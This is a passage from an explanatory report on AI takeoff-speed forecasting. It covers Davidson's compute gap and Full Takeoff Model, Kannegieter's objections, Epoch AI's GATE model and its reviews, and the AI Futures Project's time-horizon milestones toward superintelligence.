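He also said that the brain comparison ignores how uneven AI's abilities are. A calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do. Similarly, AI that is weak overall may still do 20% of the world's cognitive work if it is very good at the right tasks. It would then reach 20% with less compute than the brain comparison implies, which would widen the gap between partial and full automation. This is why he raised the estimate from people to two or three orders of magnitude. The unadjusted figures are better treated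 as a lower limit than as evidence for a gap of two orders of magnitude.

Automating part of a job may not save much time. Giving a presentation, for example, involves researching the topic, planning the talk, writing the slides, checking them and speaking. AI that can write slides from a suitably formatted plan is not much use if producing that plan takes as long as writing the slides. Davidson cites 2018 work by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, which found that machine learning could do some tasks in most occupations, but that using it usually means redesigning the job.

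Davidson imagines 100 basic tasks, of which every job uses 90, and supposes that AI is no help with a job until it can do 80 of them. If AI masters the tasks one at a time in random order, it will be of little use anywhere for a long time and will then automate most jobs at about the same point. The gap between the 20% and 100% levels would therefore be small, though the illustration doesn't quantify it. The argument also depends on a quick takeoff, because with several decades to adapt, organisations could rearrange jobs around weaker AI.

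In Cotra's formula, training compute is proportional to the time a model waits for feedback. If AI could do 20% of tasks after training with feedback every ten seconds but needed feedback a month later to learn the rest, the second kind of training would take about 260,000 times as much compute, or more than five OOMs. If the waits were one second and one year, the gap would be 7.5 OOMs. Cotra gave some support to the assumption that short waits are enough for the first tasks, since she expected short-horizon training to be enough for more than 5% of paid work, including much of customer service.

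Davidson gave this argument little weight because he doubted that the two levels of AI would differ so much in the feedback they needed. Later evidence doesn't settle the matter. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander argues that METR's results rule out the horizon of seconds, because AI already handles tasks of that length and isn't transformative. But METR measures how long tasks are, whereas Cotra's horizon is the delay before feedback during training. Models that learned mainly by predicting the next word can now complete tasks that take people hours. If anything, that suggests skills learned with quick feedback carry over to longer work, which would weaken the case for a gap above five.

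### The assumption that tasks fall in order

Using a single gap means placing every task on one scale of effective compute. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimated only the compute needed to automate 20% and 100% of tasks, and interpolated for the shares between. He borrowed the roboticist Hans Moravec's image of human abilities as a landscape and AI as a rising tide that floods the valleys first and the peaks last.

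Davidson's own evidence shows why the order may not hold. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, took about 20,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-1, an early language model of similar size. It could beat strong players at StarCraft but couldn't write a sentence. Davidson used the comparison to argue that some kinds of task need several orders of magnitude more compute than others, but it also shows that the compute a task needs depends on how the AI is trained. He lists other influences, including how much data exists, how easily someone can check an answer, and how reliable the AI has to be.

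A developer with good accounting data may therefore automate accounting before easier work that nobody has recorded. If the last few tasks lack data, more compute may not be enough to automate them, and the compute gap between partial and full automation has no definite size. Davidson partly relaxed the assumption by giving AI research a somewhat lower compute requirement than the rest of the economy.

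Davidson estimated that full automation might need a training run one to three orders of magnitude smaller if a model can make up for less training by thinking longer on each problem. Whether that narrows the gap between partial and full automation depends on how much the extra thinking also helps with the first 20% of tasks.

### Why easier AI comes sooner and takes off faster

Davidson's analysis ranks the compute needed for full automation as the most important input for takeoff speed, and the compute gap between partial and full automation as the second. A reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* put the gap first. The two inputs are connected. When Davidson reran his simulation with a median requirement of 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034, and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7.

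If full automation requires less compute, it arrives earlier because growing training runs reach the requirement sooner. Takeoff is also shorter, partly because the gap between the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and the compute needed to automate all of them has less room to be large. If full automation needs 10^31 FLOP and 10^27 is too little to automate 20% of tasks, the gap can't exceed four orders of magnitude, whereas a requirement of 10^36 allows up to nine. Davidson's best guess for the gap was therefore two to three orders of magnitude if full automation needs only 10^30 FLOP, and five to six if it needs 10^38 or more.

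Developers can also cross the gap faster if they reach it early, when they can still move many existing chips into one training run, which is much quicker than manufacturing more. In 2023 the largest run used so few of the world's AI chips that Davidson thought its share could grow by three or four OOMs. He expected room for only one or two by 2030, and a developer can't use this method once the share reaches its limit. On his assumptions at the time, developers without any help from AI would cross a gap of two OOMs in two or three years and a gap of four in about eight.

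Part of the link in his results comes from how he set up the simulation. He assumed that low requirements tend to go with small gaps and fast growth in investment, and he discarded combinations that implied AI was already automating more than 1% of the economy. The upper limit on the gap would hold without these choices, but the exact drop from 2.9 years to 1.7 depends on them. The link also may not hold if full automation needs less than about 10^28 FLOP, because developers might not have enough compute to run the many copies that would speed up research.

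If the compute required for full automation is fixed, a narrower gap between partial and full automation shortens takeoff but delays full automation. With the requirement at 10^36 FLOP, a gap of two orders of magnitude means that AI can't do 20% of tasks until 10^34 FLOP, while a gap of six means it can do so at 10^30. With the wider gap, partly capable AI starts helping with research much earlier. Full automation then comes sooner, but takeoff lasts longer because it starts so much earlier.

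Early success at partial automation could therefore mean a faster or slower takeoff than Davidson forecast, though full automation would come sooner in both cases. If AI reached 20% of tasks with much less than 10^32 effective FLOP, full automation might also need less than he thought, and takeoff could be faster. If the remaining tasks were still as hard as he expected, the compute gap between partial and full automation would be wider and takeoff slower.

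## The Full Takeoff Model step by step

Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model to include AI's help with research in his forecast. It simulates the world economy in small time steps. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up and the economy grows. This growth pays for larger training runs, which produce AI that can take over still more tasks. With his best guess for every input, takeoff lasts about five years. When he allows for uncertainty in the inputs, the median falls to about three years.

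Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also by Epoch AI, describes the accompanying website, where anyone can adjust the inputs and see how the forecast changes.

### One time step

In every step, the simulation goes through the same calculations:

1. It multiplies algorithmic efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
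2. From that figure it reads off the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform, and it checks that there is enough inference compute to replace the people doing them.
3. It moves those people to the remaining tasks and divides the world's labour, capital and compute among three activities: producing goods and services, hardware research and software research.
4. It works out how much each activity produces.
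5. It uses the results to raise algorithmic efficiency, FLOP per dollar, training budgets and GDP for the next step.

The second calculation needs a curve that links compute to automation. Davidson's best guesses are that AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^32 effective FLOP and 100% at 10^36, and the code places the other points on the curve in proportion to the gap between those two. On this curve, AI can do 5% of tasks after a training run of about 4 × 10^30 FLOP, 10% after 1.4 × 10^31 and half after 5 × 10^33.

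Because the whole curve stretches, raising the compute requirement for full automation lowers the requirement for the easiest tasks. If a forecaster raises the full automation requirement to 10^39 FLOP and leaves the 20% point where it was, the compute needed for 5% of tasks falls more than tenfold. Investors in the simulation then become interested in AI about two and a half years sooner, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about easy tasks.

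Davidson gave research on chips and algorithms its own curve, with somewhat lower compute requirements. When AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it might already be able to do 40% of the tasks in that research.

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the mathematical account of the model, gives a production function for each of the three activities, which is an equation for how much output a given set of inputs yields. The inputs are capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation, and total factor productivity (the general efficiency of the economy). Labour and total factor productivity follow paths that Davidson set in advance. The simulation calculates the rest, so AI speeds up research on chips and algorithms but not research in other fields.

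World GDP grows at about 3% a year without AI automation. Training budgets are a share of GDP, so they grow faster when GDP does. If AI raised GDP growth from 3% to 7%, spending on the largest training run would also grow four percentage points faster.

### Why each improvement costs more than the last

To turn research spending into progress, Davidson used what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model. Progress comes from research, but ideas get harder to find, so keeping up a steady pace takes more and more research. The core of the model is a power law:

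technology level ∝ (cumulative research)^r

Each time cumulative research doubles, the technology doubles r times. In terms of growth rates, if cumulative research grows by x%, the technology improves by r × x%. Ideas get harder to find for any positive r. Each doubling of the technology takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one, which is 15% more if r is 5 and 74% more if r is 1.25. Whitfill and colleagues used an equation of the same form to forecast time horizons, with r equal to 1/β.

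For hardware, the full *Takeoff speeds report* calculates r by dividing growth in FLOP per dollar by growth in the world's cumulative, inflation-adjusted spending on semiconductor research.

| Period | Growth of cumulative research | Growth of FLOP per dollar | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 8.5% | 61% | 7.1 |
| 1970–2018 | 7.9% | 53% | 6.7 |
| 2008–2018 | 5.4% | 23% | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, graphics chips only | 5.4% | 28% | 5.2 |

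Davidson set r to 5.2, so each doubling of cumulative research gives about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. He also made r shrink towards zero as chips approach physical limits, which is more pessimistic than extending the trend.

The estimate for software is much weaker. Davidson had no direct count of research effort, so he started from a dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu that used the number of authors publishing in three areas of machine learning. Those figures implied that effort grew 20% to 42% a year, though Davidson thought the true rate was probably lower. For output, he cited an OpenAI study in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months. He assumed slower progress for the algorithms that would train human-level AI, with efficiency doubling every two and a half years. The result was an r of 1.25.

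That assumption about software now looks very conservative, since the estimates of 3x to 10x a year discussed earlier imply a doubling every four to eight months. Davidson calculated that a more aggressive assumption would bring full automation two to five years closer and also shorten takeoff. The value of r matters most near the end of takeoff. If AI did all the research and there were no other bottlenecks, software progress would keep accelerating if r were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1.

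### The wake-up point

Davidson expected investment in AI to rise sharply once companies and governments recognised its value. He called this moment "wake-up" and set it at the point where AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Automating 6% is worth about $3 trillion a year, by the same arithmetic that gives $10 trillion for 20%. With his best guesses, wake-up comes roughly one OOM of effective compute before takeoff begins.

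The growth rates he used are continuous, so a rate of g multiplies a quantity by e^g each year. Human labour and equipment in hardware research grow at about 4% a year before wake-up and 17% after it, and the faster rate doubles them every four years. The growth rate of human labour in software research rises from 20% to 25%. After wake-up, world spending on AI chips doubles about every three years.

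The share of those chips that goes into the largest training run grows much faster, reaching about 10% a few years after wake-up. While the share is rising, spending on the largest run grows two- to threefold each year. Once the share stops rising, the run's budget can grow only as fast as total spending on chips.

For the 17%, Davidson looked at how fast research had grown when demand for it was strong. US defence research grew at 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research at 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base. From 2016 to 2021, the chip designer Nvidia increased its research spending by 19% a year, while TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the most advanced chips, increased its spending by only 4% to 5%. Davidson treated all of these as weak evidence and would have been surprised by a figure below 8% or above 35%.

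Faster growth in hardware research spending takes a long time to speed up chip progress, because r applies to cumulative research, and the total from past decades is much larger than any single year's budget. If annual spending growth suddenly rises from 5% to 17%, the cumulative total takes about eight years to reach a growth rate of even 10%. FLOP per dollar therefore keeps doubling about every three years at first. It would double every nine months if the cumulative total grew at 17%. Davidson worried that he had been too conservative, because he hadn't included a one-off jump in research budgets, which would shorten the lag.

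The whole treatment of wake-up is guesswork about how people will behave. The simulation doesn't model companies deciding whether a training run will pay for itself, and Davidson called his assumptions about investment "hacky". He has also pointed out that AI companies might fail to capture much of the value they create. In that case they might be unable to raise money for runs costing more than, say, $5 billion, even after wake-up.

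### How much automation raises output

When AI takes over a share x of all tasks, output rises for two reasons. The first is that people can concentrate on the tasks that remain. If AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human effort, and as long as AI matches what people used to produce on its own half, total output doubles. In general, output rises by a factor of at least

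1 / (1 − x)

The second reason is that there will soon be far more AI workers than there were people, so the automated tasks get done in much greater quantity. This helps less than it might seem to. A hospital with unlimited diagnoses still needs nurses, and output depends on how far more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Davidson combined the tasks with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution:

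output = [average of (work done on each task)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, the scarcest tasks hold everything back. Now let AI do an unlimited amount of its share. Because ρ is negative, the automated tasks drop out of the average, and only the human ones are left. There are 1 − x of them, each with 1/(1 − x) times as much work as before, so output rises by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

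Davidson's best guess for ρ was −0.5, equivalent to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67. The exponent is then 3, so the maximum is the cube of the minimum.

| Share of tasks automated | Minimum rise in output | Maximum rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25x | 1.95x |
| 50% | 2x | 8x |
| 75% | 4x | 64x |

The number of AI copies running determines where output falls between the two. With half the tasks automated, giving the AI tasks ten times as much work as the human ones multiplies output by 4.6 instead of 2. Giving them a hundred times as much multiplies it by only 6.6, because the human tasks now limit output.

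The same formula applies to research, where "output" means the research done in a year. Suppose AI can do 20% of tasks in the economy and 40% of those in research. The amount of research done each year then rises by a factor of 1.7 to 4.6. Software that was improving at 31% a year would temporarily improve at 52% to 143% a year, ignoring the difficulty of running more research in parallel. The boost then fades unless automation continues, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Growth in human research multiplies with the boost from AI, so if each doubles the research done, the total quadruples.

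If AI could do every task, the formula would set no limit on output, which would rise in proportion to the number of AIs. To avoid this, Davidson reserved a fixed share of tasks for machines and equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace. He estimated that unlimited AI with no additional equipment would raise GDP about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold, but he called these limits a wild guess. In software research, the compute used for experiments takes the place of equipment, and how much it would limit progress is disputed.

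### From eight years to three

The headline figure comes from a series of calculations, each adding something to the one before.

| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple model with no help from AI | 8 years |
| Full simulation with no help from AI | 12 years |
| Full simulation with AI automation | 5 years |
| Median when the inputs vary | 4 years |
| Median when research may also be easier to automate | 3 years |

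In the simple model, the largest run takes a growing share of the world's chips, which covers one of the four OOMs in the gap. Better algorithms, better chips and rising chip production cover the other three at about 0.4 OOMs a year, so takeoff takes roughly eight years. The full simulation adds more bottlenecks, such as the time needed to put new chip designs into production, which lengthen takeoff to twelve years. Including AI's contributions to research and economic growth then shortens it by a factor of about 2.5.

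The last two rows come from a Monte Carlo analysis, which ran the simulation 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges Davidson considered plausible. He correlated some inputs, so fast growth in one kind of AI investment usually comes with fast growth in the others. The median falls partly because low training requirements rule out large gaps, which reduces the typical gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3. It also falls because AI research is much easier to automate than other work in some runs.

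The simulated results are spread very widely around the median. The table shows them for the whole economy, alongside Davidson's personal forecast, which adjusts for what he thought the model missed.

| Percentile | Simulation (years) | Davidson's personal forecast (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 |

These figures apply only if full automation arrives before 2100. They also vary a little between versions. Elsewhere in the same summary, Davidson gives the 90th percentile as 11 years. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years instead of 2.9, and a median date for full automation of 2045 instead of 2043.

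His personal forecast has the same middle as the simulation but is wider at both ends. He gives a 10% chance to a takeoff shorter than four months and a 10% chance to one longer than 20 years. In most of the simulated takeoffs that last less than a year, the gap is small and there is plenty of room to move existing chips into one training run. In some of them, AI has also automated much of AI research before takeoff begins.

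For research tasks alone, going from 20% to 100% takes longer, with a median of 4.3 years in the simulation. AI reaches 20% of research tasks earlier than 20% of the whole economy, so this period starts while progress is still fairly slow.

Most of the acceleration comes in the last few years before full automation, so an observer would see little sign of takeoff until then. Ten years before full automation, algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.9 years in the median simulation. The doubling time falls to 2.4 years with five years to go, 1.2 years with two to go, and about ten weeks with one to go. World output doubles every 21 years at the start of that decade and about every eight months at the end, though Davidson considered these growth rates too high because the simulation has no delays in adopting AI.

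### What drives the result and what the model leaves out

Davidson tested each input by moving it from its slow-takeoff value to its fast-takeoff value while holding the others at his best guess. The compute required for full automation and the effective FLOP gap mattered most. The parallelisation penalty, the efficiency lost when more researchers work at the same time, came next, followed by the returns to software research. He then ranked how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, how strongly the remaining human tasks hold research back, and how far extra compute at runtime can make up for a smaller training run.

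An invited reviewer argued in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that testing inputs one at a time can mislead, because an input's effect may depend on the others' values. The reviewer wanted averages over many combinations instead. The reviewer also criticised Davidson for switching off the trade-off between training and thinking time in the standard version. By Davidson's estimate, switching it on moves full automation about five years earlier.

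The same reviewer doubted that algorithms and hardware simply multiply. In research by Droppo and Elibol, error fell faster with compute for the Transformer than for the older LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, much as Gundlach and colleagues later found. At the sizes in Davidson's forecast, one such design change could be worth about 150 times more than a measurement at 2023 scale would suggest. Several such changes could bring human-level AI much sooner than the simulation allows.

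Most of the delays that the model leaves out would lengthen takeoff. In the model, people whose tasks AI takes over move to new work instantly, and companies start using a new AI system as soon as it exists. Davidson expected the delay in adopting new systems to be short in AI research and chip manufacturing, where there are no customers to win over and fewer regulations. But delays could shorten takeoff by some measures if organisations adopt weak AI slowly and strong AI quickly, because the effects of both would then arrive close together.

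Even a short delay between inventing a better algorithm and using it matters near the end, when the simulated growth becomes explosive. The reviewer pointed out that progress can accelerate without limit only if this delay shrinks towards zero. The simulation sets no minimum delay, but if it always takes at least a few weeks to put an improvement to work, growth has a maximum speed.

Davidson acknowledged another reason to expect a slower takeoff. Computers took decades to go from beginner to champion level in chess, Go and draughts, so it would be surprising if AI crossed the human range in most paid work in under ten years. He suggested in reply that investment in those games had grown more slowly, that AI wasn't speeding up the research, and that the relevant range is narrower, because hardly any weak Go players are paid to play. The last point helps less than the others, because paid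 work as a whole covers a much wider range of difficulty than professional Go.

### Kannegieter's case for a longer forecast

In late 2023 Trent Kannegieter published *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, which gives five reasons to expect full automation later than Davidson did. He accepted the central feedback loop but argued that obstacles would slow it down. A later date doesn't necessarily mean a longer takeoff, because an obstacle that holds AI back before it reaches 20% of tasks delays takeoff without lengthening it.

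Two of the arguments concern training data, which more compute can't supply. Kannegieter expected the data to get worse as AI-generated text filled the internet, citing experiments in which models trained on the output of other models gradually lost the rarer parts of the original data. Lawsuits, unions and publishers might also block access to good material. He was especially concerned about health care, which makes up 18% of the US economy and has powerful professional bodies. Davidson broadly agreed but thought AI-generated data might end up better than ordinary internet text.

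Kannegieter also argued that models of the 2020 type couldn't reason abstractly, however much compute they had, and so couldn't be trusted with work where mistakes are dangerous. Part of his evidence was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles on which people averaged 84% and the best program had reached 31% by November 2023. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has since verified a score of 97.5% for an Anthropic model (*Claude Opus 5*, July 2026).

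Puzzles with clear answers are still easier than the unpredictable situations Davidson had in mind, such as a self-driving car meeting a lorry loaded with traffic lights. If a few jobs involving such situations can't be automated for years, takeoff lasts longer even though most work has been automated. Davidson thought the ability to generalise might come with scale, but he accepted that full automation might need new algorithms, for instance for memory, and that waiting for them could cause a long delay.

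The third argument is that the automation formula's minimum of 1/(1 − x) holds only if AI does as much on each task as the people it replaces. Kannegieter imagined a trader who earns a bank $150,000 a year and costs it $100,000 in salary. A program that earns $140,000 and costs almost nothing is worse at the job but more profitable, so the bank should use it. The people AI replaces may also not find equally productive work. Kannegieter cited research by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo which found that each additional robot per thousand American workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points. Automating half of all tasks might therefore raise GDP by half instead of doubling it.

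Davidson conceded that his GDP figures were unrealistic but doubted that they mattered much, because the share of GDP that goes into AI can change far more than GDP itself. If output grows by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2, and the share stays the same, training budgets are only a quarter smaller. That is about an eighth of an order of magnitude, or two to four months of growth at the speeds in his simple model. The objection is stronger if disappointing results also delay wake-up, as he acknowledged.

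Kannegieter's fourth concern was a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and he estimated that losing it would set AI back by 20 months, the time a competitor would need to match its technology. He quoted an April 2023 survey in which scholars of international relations gave an average chance of about 24% that China would attack within a year, though no attack occurred in that time. His estimate leaves out the time competitors would need to build enough factories to replace TSMC's output, which could be longer than 20 months. However, developers could keep improving their algorithms on the chips they already had.

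The remaining argument has the clearest effect on the simulation. In Davidson's standard settings, a year's research equals that year's inputs raised to the power 0.7, so doubling the number of researchers produces about 1.6 times as much progress. Kannegieter thought the exponent should be far lower. Besiroglu's dissertation, which Davidson had cited, estimated it at between 0.02 and 0.13 for machine learning. With an exponent of 0.1, doubling the number of researchers increases progress by only 7%. Entering 0.1 on the website moved the predicted date of full automation from 2040 to 2045. A commenter who made the same change with other inputs got a delay of two or three years.

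Kannegieter attributed the low exponent to duplicated effort. Rival companies and countries pursue the same inventions in secret, and excited investors put money into hopeless projects. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, replied that this is true of many industries. Kannegieter agreed but said that the hype around AI made it worse. Kokotajlo accepted this but doubted that it would change the forecast significantly.

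Davidson gave three reasons to expect a smaller penalty for AI researchers than for people. When a field expands quickly, salaries rise and the same money buys less research, so estimates based on spending overstate how much work is duplicated. The average quality of human recruits also falls as a field grows, whereas copies of an AI system are all equally good. Finally, a developer can avoid some of the inefficiency of parallel work by running fewer copies at a higher speed. If the penalty were severe, that option would be extremely valuable, so AI would speed up research even more once it reached human level.

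Another problem is that lowering the exponent without re-estimating r, the returns to software research, exaggerates the delay. Davidson estimated r from how fast software had improved as the field grew. If additional researchers had contributed almost nothing, r would have to be much higher to account for the same history.

Economists have since given the penalty more attention. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) contrasts research with ordinary production. Two identical factories make twice as many goods, but two teams that write the same paper have produced only one paper. Doubling every input to research therefore needn't double the rate of progress, even when all the researchers are AI systems. Running fewer copies faster avoids the problem only as far as the hardware allows, and faster thinking doesn't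 shorten experiments that take months to run.

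## Later models that add investment, measured abilities and the wider economy

Davidson chose the growth of AI investment by judgement and based the compute needed for full automation on comparisons with the brain. Later modellers have tried to replace both guesses. Epoch AI's GATE calculates how much it would be worth spending on AI at each date. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, uses measured time horizons instead of comparisons with the brain. A group that includes Davidson has worked out under what conditions research and economic growth would speed each other up without limit.

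### How GATE works

GATE is short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. A quantity is endogenous when the model calculates it instead of taking it as given, and the most important one in GATE is investment. In the Full Takeoff Model, spending speeds up by a preset amount once AI can do 6% of tasks. In GATE, an imaginary global planner instead looks ahead and chooses the spending that leaves people best off over time.

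In the model described in Epoch AI's technical paper *GATE* (2025), a planner divides each year's output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as buildings. It also divides compute between training and inference. Every dollar spent on AI means less consumption now and more later, and the planner discounts later benefits by 5% a year. A computer searches for the best plan by guessing all the decisions over many decades, then adjusting them until it can't find an improvement.

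Three modules calculate what each plan would achieve. The first converts spending into effective compute. An Nvidia H100 chip costs about $30,000 and can perform roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, or 10^18 FLOP per dollar. Expanding the world's chip supply costs extra because chip factories take about two years to build, and this extra cost rises more than quadratically with the pace of expansion. Wear and obsolescence remove about 30% of the existing stock each year. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware improves only new ones.

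Research on hardware and software follows the same equation:

growth rate of efficiency = θ × efficiency^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

Here θ sets the overall pace, φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra spending helps. GATE also lowers the growth rate towards zero as chips and algorithms approach assumed limits.

The second module turns effective compute into automation. If f₀ is the share of tasks already automated at the start, then:

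share automated = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

C is the size of the largest training run, C₀ is the size at which automation starts to rise, and T is the size needed for full automation. If f₀, the share of tasks AI can do at C₀, were 5%, and the largest training run were halfway between C₀ and T in orders of magnitude, AI could do 52.5% of tasks. The ratio of T to C₀ is GATE's version of the effective FLOP gap, but it starts where automation begins to rise, which may not be at 20%.

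Extra inference compute can make up for less training. In the paper's example, a model trained with 10^30 FLOP and allowed 100 times the usual inference compute can do the same tasks as one trained with 10^31 FLOP. The rest of the inference compute runs "digital workers". The number of workers on a task equals the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person.

The third module calculates what people and digital workers produce together. It combines tasks using the Full Takeoff Model's formula, but its default ρ is −0.65 rather than Davidson's −0.5, so a shortage of human work limits output slightly more. It then combines labour with capital, which has a weight of 0.35. With these settings, automating half of all tasks and running unlimited digital workers would multiply the effective supply of labour by at most 5.8. Output would rise only about threefold until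 the capital stock caught up.

By default, the simulation starts with world output of $110 trillion, 3.6 billion workers and $450 trillion of capital. It assumes that workers whose tasks AI takes over move to other tasks at once, though users can instead assume that these workers never work again. It also assumes that technology outside AI doesn't improve.

### What GATE predicts

In a release post also called *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI reported that investment in compute might exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. Most of this spending comes before AI produces much value, because the planner expects large returns later. Even with modest returns to research, the world can gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. During that time, the economy grows 6% to 60% a year, which is 2 to 20 times its recent rate of about 3%.

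The AI Futures Project reports that GATE's median settings produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything, in 2034.

The investment figures are hard to take literally. With the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, or almost $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI called this unrealistic and blamed the assumption that software alone can replace people in every task, although physical work would also need robots. The planner's certainty must also raise investment, since real investors don't know that full automation is coming or how much compute it will take.

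Epoch AI built two optional additions to GATE that reduce early spending. In one, the planner considers several automation curves, some of which level off before 100%, and rules some out as evidence arrives. In the other, the planner underestimates the returns to research, much as a company does when its rivals will share the benefits of its discoveries. But the true curve reaches full automation in both cases, so a planner who worries that AI will stall is always wrong. GATE can therefore show how investors should behave if enough compute will eventually automate everything, but it can't provide evidence that this will happen.

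Epoch AI's guide to the model says the results are not its own forecasts and warns that the numbers are much less reliable than the general pattern. Because the computer sometimes fails to find the best plan, the guide suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether a surprising result persists. The general pattern is still informative, since it shows that if investors expect full automation, it makes sense for them to spend heavily before AI earns much. Davidson's fixed wake-up point doesn't allow for this.

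The technical paper adds a limit that GATE leaves out: the time needed to move data between chips. It cites work by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, who found that this delay could severely restrict training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. The limit applies to physical compute, so better algorithms could still raise effective compute above that range.

### The reviews by Greenblatt and Golub

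Epoch AI published reviews of GATE by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and Ben Golub, an economist. In *Comments from Ryan*, Greenblatt said GATE was better than earlier models at showing how money earned from AI pays for more chip factories. But he thought it made "fatal assumptions" about takeoff that amounted to ignoring superhuman performance. He argued that AI trained with more compute should get better at research, and might build factories faster or find a way around the existing supply chain.

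GATE's equations support this criticism. Research progress depends on how much money goes into it, regardless of who or what does the work. Better AI therefore speeds up research only by giving the planner more money for it, or more reason to spend. A user could raise λ to imitate automated research, but the higher value would then apply from the first year, when people still do most of the work. The cost of expanding chip production also follows a fixed formula, however capable AI becomes. (The AI Futures Project describes GATE as dividing AI research into tasks that AI gradually takes over. That describes the Full Takeoff Model, not GATE.)

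Greenblatt also noticed that GATE has no separate budget for experiment compute, although he believed developers used more compute for research than for training or useful inference. When he tried the website, even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the takeoff he considered most likely.

Golub was far more positive and recommended publication. He praised the model for including the different effects of better software and better hardware, which he thought no economic model had done before. His main criticism was that ρ never changes. He cited research by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs on how the relationship between people and AI shifts as AI improves. AI might at first make experienced staff more valuable by doing routine work for them, but later supervise or replace them. A changing ρ could overturn several of GATE's predictions.

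Golub also wanted Epoch AI to study how taxes and subsidies would change the planner's path. He noted that a planner and a perfectly competitive market would choose the same investments if the benefits of research didn't spill over to others. Economists usually conclude from such spillovers that companies do too little research. He wasn't sure this was true of AI, because companies also ignore the risks they impose on everyone else.

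Epoch AI thanked both reviewers when it released GATE but didn't answer them point by point. In the technical paper, it acknowledges that a constant ρ is too simple, citing the same work by Ide and Talamàs, and names competitive markets as a subject for future research. The paper's list of limitations doesn't mention superhuman performance, which leaves Greenblatt's main objection unanswered.

### From time horizons to an automated coder

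By 2025 METR had measured the time horizons of many models, and the AI Futures Project thought these measurements were better evidence than Cotra's and Davidson's comparisons with the brain. The project's model converts effective compute into a time horizon and extends the trend until the horizon is long enough for AI to take over all of a developer's programming.

METR's own extrapolation extends the horizon's year-to-year growth. The AI Futures Model instead ties growth to effective compute, so progress slows if compute or the number of researchers grows more slowly, and speeds up as AI helps with the research. As in the Full Takeoff Model, new ideas get harder to find.

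The model tracks five milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A developer would sooner lose all its human programmers than its AI programmers |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Replace every human in AI research, with judgement as good as the best person's |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the developer's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and its median researcher |
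| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Exceed the best people by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The date of the Automated Coder depends heavily on two judgements, the first of which is the shape of the trend. By default, each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the one before. The modellers argue that the horizon must eventually become infinite, because AI will some day beat people at tasks of any length, and that steady doubling would never make it infinite. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, calculated in December 2025 that steady doubling would delay his Automated Coder date by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent models, the date became 2030.

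The modellers must also interpret the measurements by judging how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs, which no measurement can settle. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had cut his requirement from three years to one, at 80% reliability, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, this change alone moves the forecast milestone about six months earlier.

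The same update moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had added results from newer models and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier. In a later update in 2026, the AI Futures Project said its timelines had shortened slightly again.

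These medians include personal adjustments to the model's output. In December 2025 the model gave late 2030 with Lifland's settings, but he chose mid-2032 to allow for data shortages and undiscovered mistakes.

### From an automated coder to superintelligence

Once AI does all the programming, a developer can test ideas as fast as its experiment compute allows. Progress then depends increasingly on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. In the model, AI's taste improves with effective compute. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, which raises effective compute further.

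Whether this loop accelerates depends on how long it takes to double the speed-up that AI gives to research. Let b be the length of each doubling relative to the previous one, counting only improvements in taste. If the first doubling takes D months and b is below 1, any number of doublings fits into a total of:

D / (1 − b) months

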